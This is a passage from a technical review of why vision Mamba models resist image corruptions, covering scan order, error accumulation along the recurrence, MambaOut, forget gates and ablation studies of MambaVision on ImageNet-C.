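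TRUST can process the scan orders one at a time or in parallel. Each order takes about 135 milliseconds for a single image, so processing six one at a time takes about 0.8 seconds. Processing them in parallel keeps the time nearly constant, but six orders then need 1.5 times the 2.1 gigabytes of memory that the model otherwise uses, which is still modest. Any method that updates weights during use is slower than only classifying the image.

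The parallel and sequential versions train the models slightly differently. According to the published pseudo-code, the sequential version starts each update from the weights that the previous order produced, so the six saved models are successive stages of one training run. The parallel version gives each order its own copy of the scan module and its own share of the batch, so the models are more independent but each learns from fewer images.

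### Shuffling the sequence during training

A network trained on many scan orders might depend less on any one of them. *Shuffle Mamba* (2024) uses this idea to combine images from different types of sensor. It adds position information to the patches, shuffles them at random, runs the scan and puts the outputs back in their original places. Unlike the patch-shuffle test, this changes the scan's path but not the image's layout.

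Shuffling the scan order gives every pair of patches the same expected distance along the path, about 66 steps for 196 patches. In an ordinary row-by-row scan, a patch is one step from its neighbour to the right and 14 steps from the one below. Random orders remove this bias towards horizontal neighbours, but they separate patches that are close together in the image, so the network has to rely more on position information to recover local detail.

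*Stochastic Layer-Wise Shuffle* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024; cited in *Vision Mamba in Remote Sensing*, 2025) proposes random shuffling within a network's layers to improve the training of Vision Mamba. This could plausibly make a model more tolerant of blank patches, because during training the model could not rely on particular neighbours coming just before each patch in the scan. Shuffling seems less likely to help with noise or blur, which damage every patch regardless of order. Training the same network with and without shuffling, then comparing the two versions on images with blank patches and on ImageNet-C, would test these predictions.

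## Which part of the model produces the robustness?

It is unclear which part of a vision Mamba model makes it robust, because no published study appears to have tested the same network on ImageNet-C with and without its scan. Indirect evidence suggests that the scan plays a fairly small part. Networks without a scan classify clean images about as well as VMamba, and a trained MambaVision loses far less accuracy without its scan mixers than without its attention mixers. There is also little evidence that errors accumulate along the scan.

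### Do errors build up along the scan?

A state with a single number and a fixed gate of 0.1 is enough to check the argument from Du and colleagues that small errors add up along the scan:

hₜ = 0.9hₜ₋₁ + 0.1xₜ

If damage changes one input by d, the state changes by 0.1d, and each later step multiplies that change by 0.9. The change falls to 0.035d after ten steps and to 0.01d after 22.

Noise in every patch does build up, but only to a limit. If the noise has standard deviation σ and is independent from patch to patch, its variance in the state after n steps is

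0.01σ²(1 − 0.81ⁿ)/(1 − 0.81)

The standard deviation is therefore 0.10σ after one step and 0.22σ after ten, and it never exceeds 0.23σ, so a path of 3,136 patches leaves no more noise in the state than a path of 100. A constant signal passes at full strength because 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves more than fourfold.

This recurrence is a smoothing filter that suppresses whatever changes quickly from patch to patch and keeps whatever changes slowly, including damage that neighbouring patches share. If the noise in each patch has a correlation of 0.9 with the noise in the previous patch, the noise remaining in the state has a standard deviation of 0.71σ. If a change in brightness raises every input equally, the state rises by the same amount.

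VMamba's clearest lead over ConvNeXt is on fog and frost, but smoothing along the scan path should help more against grainy noise than against fog. Smoothing therefore can't be the main reason for that lead.

Blank patches make the state lose information rather than build up errors. After ten in a row, it keeps only 35% of what it held. The loss is temporary, and ten intact patches then bring the state back to 77% of full strength.

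### What the example leaves out

In a trained model, the gate varies with the input through Δ. For a fixed gate g, the noise left in the state is σ√(g/(2 − g)), so a smaller gate leaves less noise.

| Gate | Noise left in the state | Old content left after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07σ | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.23σ | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.58σ | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.90σ | practically none |

If a corruption raised every gate from 0.1 to 0.5, the state would hold more than twice as much noise and almost nothing from distant patches. The error would still be bounded, but the state would average the wrong patches.

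B and C also depend on the input. B multiplies the content of a patch before it enters the state, so a corruption that raises both B and the content by 10% raises their product by 21%. C acts only on the output, so an error in C affects the result for its own patch but not the state that the scan carries forward.

Scanning in several directions improves robustness. If a network averages a forward and a reverse scan, each with a gate of 0.1, the two share only the current patch, and the remaining noise falls from 0.23σ to 0.18σ. Blank patches also do less harm. At the first intact patch after a gap of ten, the forward state has recovered to only 41% of full strength, but the reverse scan has not yet reached the gap, so its state is still at 100%. A scan by columns reaches the same ten patches one at a time. On a 14-by-14 grid, 13 intact patches separate each blank one from the next, so the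 state never falls below 87%.

Residual connections add a block's input to its output. This preserves an intact patch's content even if the scan delivers a damaged context, but it also passes on a noisy patch's noise unfiltered. If a block adds the state to the patch with equal weight, the signal doubles and the noise rises by 12%. The noise therefore falls by 44% relative to the signal, which is a much smaller reduction than the scan achieves alone.

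These calculations illustrate the equations and are not evidence about trained models, which have many channels with different gates and nonlinear layers between the scans. The experiments don't support the accumulation argument either. Du and colleagues based it on the finding that scattered missing pixels hurt VMamba more than missing patches. However, in the same tests, Swin, which has no scan, did better than VMamba with missing patches and worse with missing pixels, so the gap between the two conditions must be even larger for Swin. Making Vim's path almost four times as long also slightly reduced the extra error that corruption causes.

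Du and colleagues suggest adding small disturbances to the hidden state during training, so that the model relies less on earlier steps. They also suggest regularising the network to make its output depend less on B and C. They did not test either idea.

### Changing the recurrence

*MuonSSM* does test a changed recurrence inside a tiny MambaVision. It treats the state as a matrix S, to which each patch adds the product of a value vector v and a key vector k. The new version limits the size of each addition and passes it through a second matrix, M, that carries momentum from one step to the next:

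Mₜ = γMₜ₋₁ + NS(τβₜvₜkₜᵀ)

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Dₜ + Mₜ

Here D controls forgetting, γ sets how long the momentum lasts, and τ and β scale the addition. NS is one step of the Newton–Schulz method. It divides the addition by its overall size, then applies a polynomial to the singular values, which measure the addition's strength in different directions. The product of two vectors has only one nonzero singular value. The division sets this value to 1, and the polynomial changes it to 3.4445 − 4.7750 + 2.0315 = 0.701.

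Every patch therefore adds to the state with the same strength, except when the addition is vanishingly small. A damaged patch can't make one very large addition, but the network also can't protect the state by reducing what that patch adds. Momentum also prolongs the patch's influence. If γ and the forgetting factor were both 0.9, the patch's effect on the state would peak eight or nine steps later, at 3.9 times its initial size. The equations alone thus give no clear reason to expect better robustness.

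The table shows the published results before and after this change for Mamba and two other recurrences, LongHorn and Gated DeltaNet.

| Recurrence | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 81.08 → 81.19 | 12.31 → 12.57 | 112.84 → 112.52 |
| LongHorn | 81.63 → 82.01 | 13.12 → 13.53 | 111.68 → 111.24 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 79.92 → 80.31 | 11.85 → 12.33 | 114.12 → 113.56 |

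*MuonSSM* calls the reduction in mCE significant, but it is only 0.3 to 0.6 points. For LongHorn and Gated DeltaNet, accuracy rises almost as much on clean images as on corrupted ones, so there is hardly any gain in robustness. The paper reports no repeated training runs for the vision models, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The baseline is a more serious problem. An accuracy of 12.31% means an error rate of 87.7%, about 1.11 times AlexNet's average of 78.9%, which fits an mCE of about 112 with AlexNet as the reference. If this figure is right, a network with 81% accuracy on clean images does worse than AlexNet on corrupted ones.

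Other results make that very hard to believe. In Malik and colleagues' scores, MambaVision-T makes fewer errors than ResNet-50, which does much better than AlexNet. The unadapted VMamba in the TRUST study was 38.7% accurate even at the highest severity.

The *MuonSSM* baseline also gets ordinary scores on other difficult images, 42.35% on ImageNet-R and 20.57% on ImageNet-A. The trained network is therefore probably sound, and the error is more likely in how the corrupted images were prepared or scored. Until someone repeats the test, the paper's ImageNet-C results are poor evidence about the recurrence.

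### Removing the scan before training

A more direct approach is to build a similar network without a scan. Yu and Wang (2024), in *MambaOut*, started from the Mamba block and left out its state-space model. The remaining block, called a gated convolutional block, computes

Y = (TokenMixer(X′W₁) ⊙ σ(X′W₂))W₃ + X

where X′ is the normalised input, the W matrices hold learned weights, σ is an activation function and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. In a Mamba block, the token mixer is a short convolution followed by a scan. In MambaOut, it is only a depthwise convolution over a 7-by-7 neighbourhood, which Yu and Wang apply to some of the channels to save time.

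MambaOut argues that scanning suits tasks that involve long sequences and let each step use only earlier ones, and that image classification has neither property. The whole image is available at once, and in the paper's experiments, restricting a vision transformer's attention to earlier patches lowered its accuracy.

"MambaOut: Do We Really Need Mamba for Vision?" defines a long sequence using the number of operations in a transformer block, which is 24D²L + 4DL² for L patches and D channels. The second term is larger than the first when L exceeds 6D. For ViT-S, with 384 channels, that threshold is 2,304 patches, far above the usual 196. Object detection and segmentation exceed it, with about 4,000 patches.

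The threshold marks where attention becomes computationally demanding, though, and a scan may not become more accurate at the same point. The results only partly fit the argument. "V9" is a later version of VMamba with a redesigned block.

| Test | MambaOut | VMamba | VMamba V9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet accuracy, S (%) | 84.1 | 83.5 | 83.6 |
| COCO detection, T (AP) | 45.1 | 46.5 | 47.4 |
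| COCO detection, S (AP) | 47.4 | 48.2 | 48.7 |
| ADE20K segmentation, T (mIoU) | 47.4 | 47.3 | 48.3 |
| ADE20K segmentation, S (mIoU) | 49.5 | 49.5 | 50.6 |

MambaOut classifies slightly better than VMamba but detects objects less well. In segmentation, it matches the original VMamba and trails the newer version, V9, by about a point. VMamba improved by the same amount when its block changed, so V9's lead may not come from the scan.

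MambaOut lacks VMamba's scan, but it also has a larger convolution than VMamba's 3-by-3 one and was trained with its own settings. Its results show that a good classifier doesn't need a scan, but not how much the scan contributes in VMamba.

Yu and Wang did not test corrupted images, and there appears to be no published ImageNet-C comparison between MambaOut and VMamba. The nearest substitute is ConvNeXt, whose 7-by-7 convolution MambaOut borrows. Its average error excluding fog and frost nearly equals VMamba's at the tiny and base sizes. MambaOut might therefore be nearly as robust as VMamba to most corruptions, but this is a guess based on a related network.

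### How VMamba and MambaOut store information

*Norm or Direction?* (Yu and Park, 2026) comes closest to a robustness test of the two networks. It evaluated their tiny versions on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual viewpoints, rotations and backgrounds. MambaOut-T was 46.1% accurate and VMamba-T 45.4%, compared with 81.5% and 81.3% on clean ImageNet images. VMamba's clean score is about a point below its published accuracy, so the test conditions may have differed from the usual ones. Still, the results give no sign that removing the scan makes a network more fragile when viewpoint or background changes.

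Yu and Park also found that the two networks represent images differently. They separated each patch's final feature vector into its length and direction. In MambaOut, the longest vectors lie on the main object and carry most of the information about its class. In VMamba, the longest vectors often lie in the background, and the class information is mainly in the directions.

When Yu and Park gave every vector the same length and classified images from one patch at a time, accuracy averaged 52.5% for VMamba and 31.5% for MambaOut. Removing length information from the features used for segmentation lowered VMamba's score from 47.9 to 47.5 mIoU and MambaOut's from 47.1 to 41.5.

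This could make VMamba more robust to corruptions that mainly weaken features without changing their directions. Yu and Park also replaced one final feature vector at a time with the image's average, and found that VMamba draws its evidence from a larger part of the object. That might help it cope when damage hides a small area. But they worked with clean images, and real corruptions probably change both the length and direction of feature vectors.

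The scan doesn't seem to create the unusual pattern of vector lengths. Yu and Park removed the scan from VMamba, retrained the network, and still found the longest vectors in the background. They conclude that the pattern comes from the structure of VMamba's blocks, though they couldn't identify which component is responsible. They did not repeat the tests of direction on the retrained network. Comparing the retrained network with the ordinary VMamba on ImageNet-C would be a much cleaner test of the scan than any comparison with MambaOut, Swin or ConvNeXt.

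### Is the forget gate the useful part?

Removing the entire scan can't show which of its components matters. In *Demystify Mamba in Vision*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) started with linear attention and added Mamba's distinctive features separately. In its recurrent form, linear attention adds the product of a key and a value to a stored matrix at every step and never discards anything. Mamba multiplies the stored content by a forget gate, Ā, before each addition.

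Adding the forget gate raised clean ImageNet accuracy from 77.6% to 78.4%. Replacing the usual multiple attention heads with one, as in Mamba, lowered it to 73.5%. Han and colleagues attribute most of Mamba's success in vision to the forget gate and the design of the block around the scan, so not every part of the recurrence contributes to Mamba's advantage over linear attention.

Han and colleagues also explain why the gate helps. It makes old content fade at each step, so nearby patches count more than distant ones, and the amount of fading tells the network about position. Both benefits are available without a recurrence, and they tested several position encodings as substitutes for the gate. The gate's step-by-step computation slows the network, and these encodings avoid it.

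Replacing Mamba's image-dependent forgetting with a position encoding that doesn't depend on the image could change robustness even if clean accuracy stayed the same. A damaged patch could no longer make the state forget earlier patches, but the model would also lose any ability to limit that patch's effect on the state. The reported accuracies are for clean images, so they can't show which effect is larger.

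### Removing parts of a trained MambaVision

Kousar and Zia studied already trained networks. They removed a mixer by replacing its output with its average output over 256 reference images. This discards what the mixer computed about the current image, but it also shifts the features away from the values that later layers normally receive. Either effect could lower accuracy.

Kousar and Zia compared removing the mixer with a second change of exactly the same size at the same place, but with its channels shuffled at random. If the removal does more harm, the mixer's content matters. If both do equal harm, the network is simply sensitive to changes at that point.

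In MambaVision-T, removing a single mixer caused almost the same loss as the matching shuffled change, with an average difference of only 0.016 points over all 12 mixers. Removing the first attention mixer in stage three caused the largest loss of any removal, 1.13 points, but the shuffled change caused a loss of 1.29. The method can detect important content, because removing an attention layer caused a loss up to 4.2 points larger than the matching shuffled change in DeiT-S and up to 1.0 point larger in Swin-T.

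Removing all mixers of one type had much larger effects, which the next table shows as points of clean accuracy lost. For the shuffled changes, Kousar and Zia used the same shuffle throughout each stage, so that changes in different mixers added up much as they do in the real removal.

| Model | All scan mixers removed | Matching shuffled change | All attention mixers removed | Matching shuffled change |
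|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 3.9 | 1.8 | 20.6 | 7.8 |
| MambaVision-S | 3.1 | 1.5 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| MambaVision-B | 2.4 | 0.4 | 9.1 | 1.1 |

Removing the six scan mixers in MambaVision-T one at a time causes drops that add up to only 1.1 points, while removing all six together causes a drop of 3.9 points. Evidently, the remaining scan mixers compensate when one is removed. The same happens with attention, so a study that removes only single mixers would greatly underestimate the contribution of both types.

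Attention clearly seems more important. Changes of about the same size caused a loss of 0.58 points at one attention mixer and 0.08 at one scan mixer. Position may explain part of the difference, because the scan mixers come first in each stage and the network is more sensitive to disturbances at later positions. Kousar and Zia point out that their shuffled changes control for the size and place of a disturbance but can't separate the type of mixer from its depth. Separating them would require networks with the two types in varying orders.

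The scan doesn't account for all of the 3.9 points, because each scan mixer also contains a parallel branch without a scan. When Kousar and Zia removed only the scan branch from a single mixer, the model lost between 0.09 and 0.22 points. In the first three mixers, removing the scan branch caused a slightly larger loss than removing the parallel branch. In the last stage, they could not distinguish the two losses.

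These losses also come from a network that had learned to use its scans. A network trained without scans might recover much of the accuracy in other ways, as MambaOut's results suggest.

### How much depends on selection?

Selection accounts for only part of the scan's contribution. Kousar and Zia froze Δ, B and C in all the scan mixers at once by replacing them with averages. In one version, they averaged over images but kept a separate value for each position, so the parameters no longer depended on the input image. In another, they averaged over positions too. The table shows how many points of accuracy MambaVision-T lost.

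| Frozen parameters | Separate value for each position | One value for all positions |
|---|---|---|
| Δ, B and C | 0.79 | 1.14 |
| Δ only | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| B only | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| C only | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The 0.79 points are 20% of the loss from removing the scan mixers. The share is 32% in MambaVision-S and 28% in MambaVision-B. Most of the scan mixers' contribution therefore remains when the scan processes every image the same way.

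A failure of the method probably doesn't explain this modest share. Kousar and Zia applied the same freezing to a small Mamba language model that had to repeat random sequences. Its copying accuracy fell from 19% to zero when they froze either B or C alone.

In MambaVision on clean images, Δ depends mostly on patch position, so a gate that ignores the image is a better approximation than it might seem. If Δ stayed equally steady on corrupted images, damage to one patch would be unlikely to make the scan forget earlier ones, but Δ could also do little to protect the state from that damage. The result may not carry over to VMamba, which depends on scans in all four stages.

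The frozen scan still depends on distant patches. With one fixed value for all positions, the scan is exactly a long convolution, and keeping only the nearest 32 steps lowered the score by another 1.4 to 1.6 points. But most of the weight falls on nearby patches. In stage three, the scan mixers draw information from an average distance of 2 to 3 grid positions, compared with 6 to 7 for attention.

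Kousar and Zia tested longer sequences in only one case, and selection did not become more important. On images 384 pixels wide, MambaVision-T lost 5.9 points when all its scan mixers were removed, but the share of that loss due to selection fell to 16%. The network had not been trained at that size, so this is only weak evidence against the view that scans are most useful for long sequences.

### The same method on corrupted images

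Kousar and Zia also removed single mixers from MambaVision-T and tested it on corrupted images. They used 10,000 images and four ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, the middle level. They did not remove whole groups or freeze the scan parameters on these images, so the role of selection under corruption remains untested.

The table covers the first six mixers of stage three. A positive number shows how many more points of accuracy the model lost from the real removal than from the shuffled change. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

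| Mixer | Type | Contrast | JPEG | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | scan | −0.14 | −0.75* | 4.07* | −1.11* |
| 2 | scan | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.49* |
| 3 | scan | −0.14 | 0.12 | 0.81* | 0.12 |
| 4 | scan | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.87* | −0.24 |
| 5 | attention | −0.21 | −1.53* | −4.02* | −0.99* |
| 6 | attention | 0.18 | −0.93* | −0.09 | −0.97* |

Gaussian noise produces by far the largest effects. The first scan mixer's computation matters much more on noisy images than on clean ones, where the difference was only 0.08 points. Replacing the early scans with an average does more harm than an equally large random change, which makes them a less likely cause of MambaVision's weakness on noise. The first scan mixer shows the opposite pattern under JPEG compression and blur, so the scan has no general protective effect here.

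A negative number means only that the shuffled change reduced accuracy more than removing the mixer did, not that removing the mixer improves accuracy. The published table gives the differences without the total losses, so it can't show how much the network depends on any one mixer under noise.

The use of clean reference images also makes the results harder to interpret. Kousar and Zia replaced each mixer's output with its average over clean images. On a noisy image, this removes the mixer's information but also moves its output back towards normal values. If noise badly distorts a mixer's output, moving it back could offset some of the harm from losing the information. This might be why removing the first attention mixer did 4.02 points less damage than the shuffled change. Using averages from noisy images would avoid this effect.

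Depth makes this result hard to interpret too. The mixer with the 4.07-point difference is the first one after MambaVision's convolutional stages, which use batch normalisation and may pass on badly distorted features when an image is noisy. An attention mixer in the same place might have mattered just as much.
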